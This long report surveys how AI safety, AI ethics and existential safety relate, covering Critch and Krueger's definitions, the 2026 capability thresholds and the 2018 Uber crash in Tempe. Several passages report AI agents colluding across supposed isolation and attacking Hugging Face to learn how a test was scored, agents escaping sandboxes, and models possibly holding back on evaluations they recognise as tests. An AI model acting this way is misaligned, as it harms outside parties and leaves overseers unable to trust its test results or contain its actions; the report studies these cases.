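# AI Safety, AI Ethics and Existential Safety: Where They Overlap and Where They Diverge

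## What AI safety, AI ethics and existential safety mean

AI safety, AI ethics and existential safety are overlapping fields of research and policy that deal with the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, from car crashes to global catastrophes. AI ethics is the study of the principles that AI developers and AI systems should follow, and its best-known research community works on fairness, accountability and transparency. Existential safety means preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. The fields share problems, methods and some people. Their members have argued for about a decade over which harms deserve attention first, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

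### The definitions

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, provides a usable set of definitions in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He wrote it for researchers choosing a field, and he objected that several blogs treated "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" as near-synonyms.

Critch used "AI safety" in roughly its everyday sense, to mean getting AI systems to avoid risks. The term covers both self-driving cars and superintelligences, which are hypothetical machines far more intelligent than the best human minds in almost every field. Existential safety is an extreme special case of AI safety, with its own difficulties. It covers risks to humanity that are at least as morally significant as extinction.

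AI ethics, on his account, concerns the principles that developers and systems *should* follow, with some emphasis on "should". That word leaves room for people and institutions to push their own values on everyone else, so discussions often turn into debates about edge cases. AI governance means choosing norms for developers and systems and then enforcing them. For example, whether a bank's lending model may consider an applicant's postcode is an ethical question, while a regulator that forbids the practice and inspects the banks is governing.

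Alignment is narrower than any of these. It means getting an AI system to try to do what some person or institution wants (intent alignment), or to succeed in doing it (impact alignment). What they want need not be good, so a hiring tool that faithfully reproduces a prejudiced manager's preferences is well aligned with the manager. Some people use "alignment" more broadly, to mean making the whole technology serve human values, but Critch doubted that this sense would last outside a fairly closed community.

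Critch also doubted that alignment would be enough for existential safety. Most alignment research concerns one person and one system, whereas a society with advanced AI would contain many of both. Decisions can then harm people who had no part in making them. Economists call such harms negative externalities, and air pollution is the standard example. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary on Critch's work, argues that humanity could die out from the combined side effects of many AI systems even if engineers made autonomous vehicles safe and solved most similar problems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed with Critch in the comments under his post. Christiano argued that if developers can control what their systems are trying to do, fewer highly capable systems will pursue things that nobody wants, which directly lowers the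 risk. The two positions are compatible if alignment is necessary but not sufficient, though the two men disagree about how much of the danger it would remove.

"Existential risk" has a wide and a narrow sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularise the term, applied it to anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. A totalitarian regime that lasted forever would qualify, even if everyone survived. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch used "existential risk" only for extinction and put other very large harms under "societal-scale risk". He said that people argue endlessly about which futures are as bad as extinction, but much less about what extinction is. His written definition from later the same year is broader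 and includes anything of comparable moral weight. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses that broader definition in its history of the field.

From here on, this report uses "existential risk" in the wider sense, to mean a risk of human extinction or of a comparable and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale from which humanity could still recover. For example, a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors rebuilt.

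### Disputes over the word "safety"

Many writers reserve the term "AI safety" for the most extreme risks. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, for example, Häggström (2024) treats AI safety as mainly about existential risk, and AI ethics as dealing with bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and the energy that AI systems consume. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, regards the difference as one of emphasis.

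Critch told the Future of Life Institute that this usage arose because talking about safety became respectable among AI researchers around 2015 and 2016, while talking about extinction was not yet respectable. People who worried about extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism, and they kept doing so after they no longer needed one. Critch had often heard colleagues say that navigation for self-driving cars is "not really AI safety", even though failures in that software kill people.

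Critics outside the extinction-minded community have another objection to using "safety" to refer only to extinction. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) calls the label misleading because it implies that discrimination by an AI system is not a safety matter for the people it harms. The essay also objects to calling the opposite camp "ethics", because some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future and therefore to preventing extinction.

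The critics have a good case. Suppose a biased risk score leads a parole board to keep someone in prison who should have gone home. The harm to that person is physical, and an AI system helped to cause it. Critch's definition of safety as avoiding risks doesn't exclude discrimination, but a report he co-wrote, published a few months earlier, classed fairness under "non-safety issues" on the grounds that such problems often pose no immediate and direct threat to bodies or property. On the broad definition, AI safety and AI ethics overlap, and a biased hiring tool belongs to both. "AI safety" has that broad meaning below, except where a writer under discussion uses it differently.

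### The three claims of ARCHES

The earlier report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), is the fullest attempt to explain how the three notions fit together. Critch and David Krueger, who was then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, surveyed twenty-nine directions of technical research and considered how each might affect human survival. They focused on extinction rather than catastrophe in general because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They make three claims before the survey begins.

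The first is that the AI systems deployed in 2020 did not pose existential risks. They were too limited in what they could do and in where people used them.

Critch and Krueger's second claim is that solving the safety problems of present systems, such as the risk that an autonomous vehicle kills someone, might also improve existential safety. This would require the solutions to still work on much more powerful systems. They warn that a technique that works now but fails later could give developers a false sense of security. Finding out which techniques will carry over is therefore a research problem in itself.

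The third claim is that problems with present systems that the two authors don't count as safety, such as fairness, accountability and transparency, could also become relevant to existential safety. They argue that if AI comes to affect the whole world much more, ethical failures in governing it could eventually threaten human survival. They compare AI with human institutions, which can endanger the public when nobody governs them ethically and judiciously.

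In the interview, Critch described a small diagram with three nodes, in which present-day AI safety and present-day AI ethics each feed into existential safety. He said safety usually means minimising acute risks, where something happens in one place at one time and somebody tries to stop it. Just as a car should stay on the road and not overheat, humanity should stay within the range of conditions in which humans exist. Ethics supplies principles that let many parties act together without ruining things for one another. He thinks existential safety resembles both, because extinction would be sudden on a geological timescale but could play out over years and through the actions of a great many people and systems.

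The first claim is a factual one about June 2020, and later systems could make it false. The second and third are only that something "could" be relevant, which is hard to deny because almost any work on AI might turn out to matter to almost any later problem. Using them to decide what to fund or study requires knowing how often solutions carry over and how an unfair system might lead to a disaster. The third claim also depends on AI becoming far more powerful worldwide than it was when the claim was made.

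The rest of this report follows the order of these claims, starting with the evidence on the first. It then covers physical safety, then fairness, transparency and accountability, and then the two links to existential safety. The dispute between the research communities comes last because its merits depend partly on whether those links hold.

### Where the two communities came from

Concern about existential risk from AI is older than the computer. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 imagined machines gaining supremacy over the world, and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually take control. The statistician I. J. Good later described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any human designs a still cleverer one, and so on. Burden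 and colleagues point out that all of this was speculation. Organised work began only around the turn of the century. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It first aimed to build safe advanced AI, and only later turned to the dangers such a system would pose. In 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public. Funding and researchers followed, helped by the success of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that took off in 2012 and gave the field real systems to experiment on. Many members of this community also belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good.

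The AI ethics community grew from different roots, which *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* lists as research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and the academic study of science and technology in society. Public failures drove much of its growth. According to the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, bias and data privacy became widely acknowledged problems after well-publicised mistakes. Its two examples are racial bias in algorithms that rate people for parole, and data breaches that followed from the AI company DeepMind's work with the Royal Free Hospital in London. By mid-2020 the field was broad enough that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* had chapters on algorithmic injustice, disinformation, jobs, law, privacy and security. Its chapter on the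 future of the field also summarised an article on how to tell whether AI is about to destroy civilisation. Many in the community had little patience with that question. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, who called the worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

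### Why "near-term" and "long-term" divide the field badly

For years, the usual shorthand for this split was convenient but misleading. It held that people in AI ethics worked on near-term AI and people in existential safety worked on long-term AI. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the two factions "presentists" and "futurists".

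Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers actually used the two words and found that they mixed up several things. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. A problem can easily fit both descriptions or neither. Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore separated four questions that a researcher might be answering when she picks a topic:

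- *Capabilities*: does she study the AI systems of today or much more advanced ones?
- *Impacts*: does she look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further off?
- *Certainty*: does she prefer issues that people understand fairly well, or will she take on speculative ones?
- *Extremity*: does she consider harms of every size or give priority to the very largest?

Each of the four is a spectrum. The first two concern time, and the other two have more to do with motive. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that tension between the last two is a central cause of the divide, because someone who wants to work on the largest possible harms will usually have to accept more speculation.

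Separating the questions shows where people are talking past each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with survey data, which he took to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had not based his argument on its arriving soon. Etzioni was disputing when superhuman AI would arrive, but Prunkl and Whittlestone read the real disagreement as being about whether work on the risk was important and feasible at the time.

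The separation also shows what the two labels leave out. Present-day systems can have effects that last for generations, for instance if automated decisions entrench inequality irreversibly. That topic is near-term by capability and long-term by impact, so neither camp had much reason to study it. Most of Prunkl and Whittlestone's own research was in roughly this area because others had neglected it.

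Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) had already called the divide a mistake. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, they argued that policies, research directions and collaborations set up for today's problems could significantly affect later outcomes, so researchers with long-term concerns should care about them. Researchers working on current problems could in turn learn from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. In 2024, Häggström wanted to drop the terms "near-term" and "long-term" altogether. Many forecasters in 2020 still thought transformative AI was decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years. He wrote that calling something "long-term" when leading experts think it may happen this decade invites confusion.

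Still, the labels had some basis. Häggström accepts that the communities really do divide the labour, and Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that their four dimensions are not fully independent. Speculative issues do tend to involve advanced systems and enormous stakes. But this tendency is a poor basis for sorting individual problems, as four cases show. The table uses Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, but the placements are a judgement, and a reader could reasonably change some of them.

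| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One self-driving car crashes | Current | Immediate | High | Low: a few people, though possibly fatal |
| A hiring tool is biased | Current | Immediate, and possibly lasting | High for the bias, low for its long-run effects | Moderate: small harms to many people |
| A software fault strikes every car of a fleet at once | Current | Immediate | Moderate: a clear mechanism, an unknown likelihood | High, possibly catastrophic |
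| AI helps someone make a dangerous pathogen | Current to advanced | Fast, and possibly permanent | Low | Very high, possibly existential |

The single crash is the only one of the four that fully fits the old "near-term" label. Investigators can usually establish what happened, and the harm is limited to the people involved.

Bias in the hiring tool can have both immediate and lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone report that writers routinely list algorithmic bias among near-term issues, next to self-driving accidents. A rejected applicant misses out on a job this month, but if most large employers in a region buy the same tool, the same people lose out everywhere they apply, and gaps in earnings and experience can last for decades. An auditor can measure the bias by comparing how the tool scores similar candidates, but has no comparable way to measure its effects on a society over twenty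 years.

The fleet fault needs no technology beyond that of the single crash, but the cars share their software, so they can also share a mistake. If a bad update makes one car in a thousand crash within an hour of installation, a trial of a thousand cars would have about one crash. A fleet of a million would have about a thousand, all within the same hour and perhaps in the same few cities, where the hospitals could not cope. A problem can therefore be near-term in both technology and timing and still be extreme in scale. It is also partly a governance problem, since somebody has to decide how many cars may receive an update before anyone has checked it on the road.

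Timing barely helps to classify the pathogen case, because an outbreak could begin within weeks of a release and its worst outcome would be permanent. Alignment in the narrow sense offers no protection, because a system that helps a would-be mass murderer is doing what its user wants. Protection has to come from developers who make their systems refuse such requests, from controls on laboratory materials, and from public health. The greatest uncertainty is how much an AI system adds to what a determined person could already find out and do without one. The answer determines whether the risk comes from today's systems or from more capable ones that nobody has built yet.

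## Whether today's AI has reached catastrophic scale

In 2020, Critch and Krueger claimed that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk because they could do too little and were used in too few places. OpenAI still relied on the first reason in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out its policy on dangerous capabilities. The company wrote that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to release in the areas it watched most closely, and that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity.

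That reason no longer holds for cybersecurity and looks doubtful for biology. The claim still seems right if it is read strictly as a claim about extinction, but it now depends much more on developers' safeguards on capable models and on how many other things would have to go wrong.

### What the developers' thresholds mean

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical, both based on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. A model at the Critical level opens a new route with no ready precedent, so OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

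Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own scale for chemical and biological weapons, in which CB-1 concerns known kinds and CB-2 concerns new ones.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | Developer's finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity: Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reach it |
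| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: High | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Both GPT-6.2 models reach it |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat through connected equipment without human help | Neither GPT-6.2 model has this rating |
| OpenAI, self-improvement: High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | GPT-6.2 Astra reaches it, Sol does not |
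| Anthropic, CB-1 | Help to make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as reaching it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon | Anthropic judges that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 fall short |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the first Critical finding on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws that had only become public that summer. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then set it to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways to break both.

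These results are impressive, but they cover a handful of targets, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to assume that the results for browsers and operating systems would generalise to other critical systems. That is a reasonable assumption, since so much other software runs on them.

Other models soon received the same rating. In early November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported it for a model that OpenAI built to find and exploit flaws. Later that month, Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported it for GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. On a test made from recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target program in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

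Anthropic's findings on weapons are less alarming and less certain. Anthropic rated Opus 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2. It had given Mythos 5 the same rating in June, but called that rating "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic had also changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older threshold covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer one covers models that could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. On its face, the new threshold is harder to reach, so a model that falls short of it might have met the old one.

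### What outsiders have checked

The cyber findings have the best independent support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in which an AI system had to obtain the encrypted form of the administrator's password. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, relaying coverage by *The Guardian*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The average run took 15 hours and cost about $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but more slowly, and earlier OpenAI models never did.

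AISI ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat it. The network was also smaller and simpler than a real one, with no cloud services, no staff using it and no security team watching for intruders. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was probably better protected than many real company networks, and AISI thought the result was more likely to understate than overstate the models' abilities.

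Irregular, a security firm, got a more mixed result. GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But Infobae also reports that no model broke into a fully protected target, and that Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. These failures cast some doubt on whether the model meets OpenAI's threshold, which refers to hardened targets. They may only mean that the hardest challenges were better defended than most real systems.

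Software maintainers provide another check, because they have to fix the flaws that models find. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. They also developed working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a Mozilla engineer says that Anthropic's latest model roughly doubled its predecessor's results on Firefox. He is not a neutral source, because Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, but it is hard to fake flaws that need patches.

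There is much less outside evidence on biology, and the testers disagree. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews OpenAI's published results for the two models. OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra. Among outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two leading experts thought GPT-6.2 Astra was weak at coming up with threats.

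MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence behind the finding that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. The reviewers note that this evidence depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. As far as they could tell, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May, with an earlier model. The review checked Anthropic's published reasoning, which is a weaker check than independently testing the model.

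Another reason to trust the cyber findings more than the biology ones is that a high score shows a model can do something, whereas a low score may show only that it didn't do it during the test. Recent models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that remarks about possibly being tested appeared more often in the output of Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, than in that of any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic admits this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on the biology tests because it recognised them as tests. That is a guess, but nobody has ruled it out, and if it is right, "threshold not reached" is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

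Anthropic no longer bases its case for safety mainly on what its models cannot do. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* uses eight claims to argue that a misaligned model is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Only the first, that the models probably lack strong skills at acting covertly, is mainly about ability. Most of the others concern how the models are inclined to behave and whether safeguards would catch misbehavior. One is that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from a severe misalignment it has failed to notice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk is low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

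### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to attack only practice targets, but they broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, seemingly mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not realize until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

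The incident undermines one assumption in the 2020 claim, which was about *deployed* AI. OpenAI had not released these agents to do this work for anyone, and no malicious user had directed them. Based on later tests, the company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but the agents in its laboratory had weaker ones. A rule that applies only on release would therefore have missed the problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents the incident as a sign of growing risk. The company paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its defences.

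The incident is more limited as evidence about catastrophe. The agents attacked one company for a narrow purpose, and the attack ended within three days. The known damage falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The agents' cooperation also doesn't show that they had a lasting aim beyond the test.

The week's delay is harder to dismiss, because an attack on a hospital network or a power company could do most of its damage in that time. The incident was also not the only one. UNIAN reports that in recent months agents have increasingly left their test environments and attacked real infrastructure, including Australia's health ministry and US government portals.

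Newer models may be better behaved. OpenAI built a follow-up test in which a model facing very hard or impossible tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Anthropic ran similar tests, most of which a model could solve only by escaping its confinement. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But some of that improvement may not carry over to real use if the newer models recognise tests more often.

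### How far the systems reach

Critch and Krueger's second reason, scope, has also weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, and it is also the first at the Critical level. OpenAI released its successors directly to paying ChatGPT users, including businesses and universities. Any software company can build GPT-6.2 Astra into its own products for $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) it sends to the model and $40 per million it receives.

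Far fewer people have access to the models' dangerous abilities than to the models themselves. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Fable, which blocks high-risk cyber work and most biology research, and as Mythos, which organisations must apply to use. These barriers can fail. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 at first resisted such tricks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had to adjust it. Other layers of defence are meant to catch what the models fail to refuse.

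Any leak matters more because attacks are cheap. At the average price in the AISI test, a thousand attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $168,000, which a criminal gang could afford. The gang would no longer need a thousand skilled hackers, but it would first need a model without its safeguards, and real networks would differ from the simulation.

AI also does a growing share of the work of developing its successors. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

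Still, the number of people who use AI is a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe, which depends on how much authority AI systems have over things that people cannot do without. Millions of people can ask a chatbot for help with their work without giving it any control over a power station. Sceptics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress the difference between what an AI system can do and the power that people give it.

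### Contributing to a catastrophe and causing extinction

An AI system contributes to a catastrophe when it causes part of it and people or circumstances cause the rest. For example, a model might find a security flaw, which a criminal group then uses to attack a hospital network that has no backups. Today's models can plausibly contribute in this way.

People already appear to be trying to use AI models for weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work could support the development of biological weapons. Mondo's *Razvijali biološko oružje pomoću AI* reports about 35 attempts since November 2025 by people whom Anthropic suspected of working on weapons with state support, and at least five cases in which users got past the safeguards. Research on toxins can equally serve medicine, and Anthropic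 concedes that the purpose is often hard to establish. It became suspicious because the users hid their identities and locations.

Anthropic repeated the warning when it applied to sell shares to the public. Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report by a Russian state agency, quotes the filing as saying that the company's most capable models have shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people seeking such weapons. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so this one adds little to the test results. The filing also mentions an existential threat, but as one that sufficiently advanced AI could pose without proper safeguards and oversight.

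Harm can be severe by OpenAI's definition and still be far smaller than extinction. Eight thousand deaths would meet the definition, and they would amount to one person in a million worldwide. A model can therefore deserve a Critical rating in cybersecurity without being anywhere near able to end humanity.

Critch and Krueger use a much more demanding standard. Their report centers on a hypothetical property called prepotence. A prepotent AI would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it. They add that such a system need not match human intelligence in every respect, so today's models can't be ruled out just because they are worse than people at some things. But the Hugging Face incident falls far short of that standard, because the attack ended within three days and OpenAI was still able to pause its training afterwards.

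Forecasts of extinction also mostly concern later systems. Critch and Krueger quote a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. The question was about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise places the loss of human control in a future with superintelligence. Neither source supports the idea that present systems could cause extinction, and neither rules it out for the systems of the next few years.

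Biology is the area where AI could soonest go from contributing to a catastrophe to causing one. An engineered pathogen would spread without further help from the AI that helped design it, so the AI would not have to be unstoppable. OpenAI associates its Critical level for biology with millions of possible deaths, which is far short of extinction but well above the minimum it sets for severe harm. It has not rated GPT-6.2 Critical, but thezvi quotes the company as saying it is beginning to prepare for models that cross the Critical threshold.

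## Physical safety and the case of autonomous vehicles

Critch and Krueger used autonomous vehicles as their example of current safety work that might carry over to much more powerful systems. The example is useful because driverless cars have been on public roads for years, some have killed or injured people, and investigators have published unusually detailed accounts of what went wrong.

Some of what engineers have learned from autonomous vehicles carries over, but not the most convincing way to show that a car is safe, which is to drive it a very long way and count the crashes.

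### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system, was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry, lit road. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then kept reclassifying her.

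| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
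| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. That need not have been fatal, since a car shouldn't hit a bicycle either. But whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was walking steadily. The designers had also made no allowance for jaywalking. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it tracked that person continuously as a pedestrian.

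The car hit the woman at 39 mph. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to steer around her, and only harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use would have prevented the collision. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had built in a one-second pause after the software detected an emergency. During the pause, the software would check the hazard and the driver could take over, but nothing alerted the driver that the pause had begun. When it ended, the car was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid the crash altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently.

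The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car's own braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also showed that the standard car could avoid the collision or slow down a lot before impact.

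That left the driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. But she had already completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. They get worse at it as the machine gets more reliable.

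About five months before the crash, Uber had made the driver's job harder by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one. It rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at its drivers, although the footage it did review had shown 18 drivers breaking the phone rules in less than a year. Its self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Uber trained its drivers to look out for jaywalkers, so it knew about the hazard that its software did not account for.

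The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### The general problems behind the crash

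Two years before the crash, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five accident problems that researchers could study without discussing superintelligence, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because its objective included only cleaning (negative side effects), or hide a mess instead of removing it (reward hacking). It might handle some things badly because people had too little time to check its work (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new methods (unsafe exploration), or use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distribution shift).

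The Tempe crash fits several of these problems, but none perfectly. It resembles distribution shift in that a person was walking a bicycle across a wide road at night, and the software was not designed to allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks. However, Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its drivers had met jaywalkers before. The designers' model of the street did not match the real one, and Uber could fix much of the mismatch without a scientific breakthrough. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to allow for jaywalking. In Uber's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

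Uber's braking rules resemble the side-effects problem described by Amodei and colleagues, in which an objective focused on one thing can imply indifference to everything else. The rules were meant to prevent needless hard braking, and they gave no weight to whether the car hit someone at 39 mph or more slowly. Uber's system was not a robot maximising a reward, so the comparison is loose. It is still useful because Uber benefited from fewer false alarms while people outside the car bore much of the risk.

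In discussing safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues described a simple, fixed routine that takes over a robot helicopter when it gets too close to the ground. Volvo's emergency braking was a routine of this kind, and Uber turned it off. Amodei and colleagues also warned that human oversight fails when a system acts too often or too quickly for people to judge its actions. In Tempe, the driver got her first alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

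Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argued that such a list misses much of what goes wrong in practice. They compared its definitions with real failures, including the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The Tesla driver could have overridden the car's Autopilot system at any time, so the safety feature worked as designed, but he had come to rely on the automation too much to use it. Their medical example was IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million. Privacy laws kept patient records out of reach, so Watson based its recommendations on guidelines and published studies. The recommendations were often too general to help, and no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe concluded that real accidents usually come from how companies, users and safety features interact, rather than from a technical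 malfunction alone.

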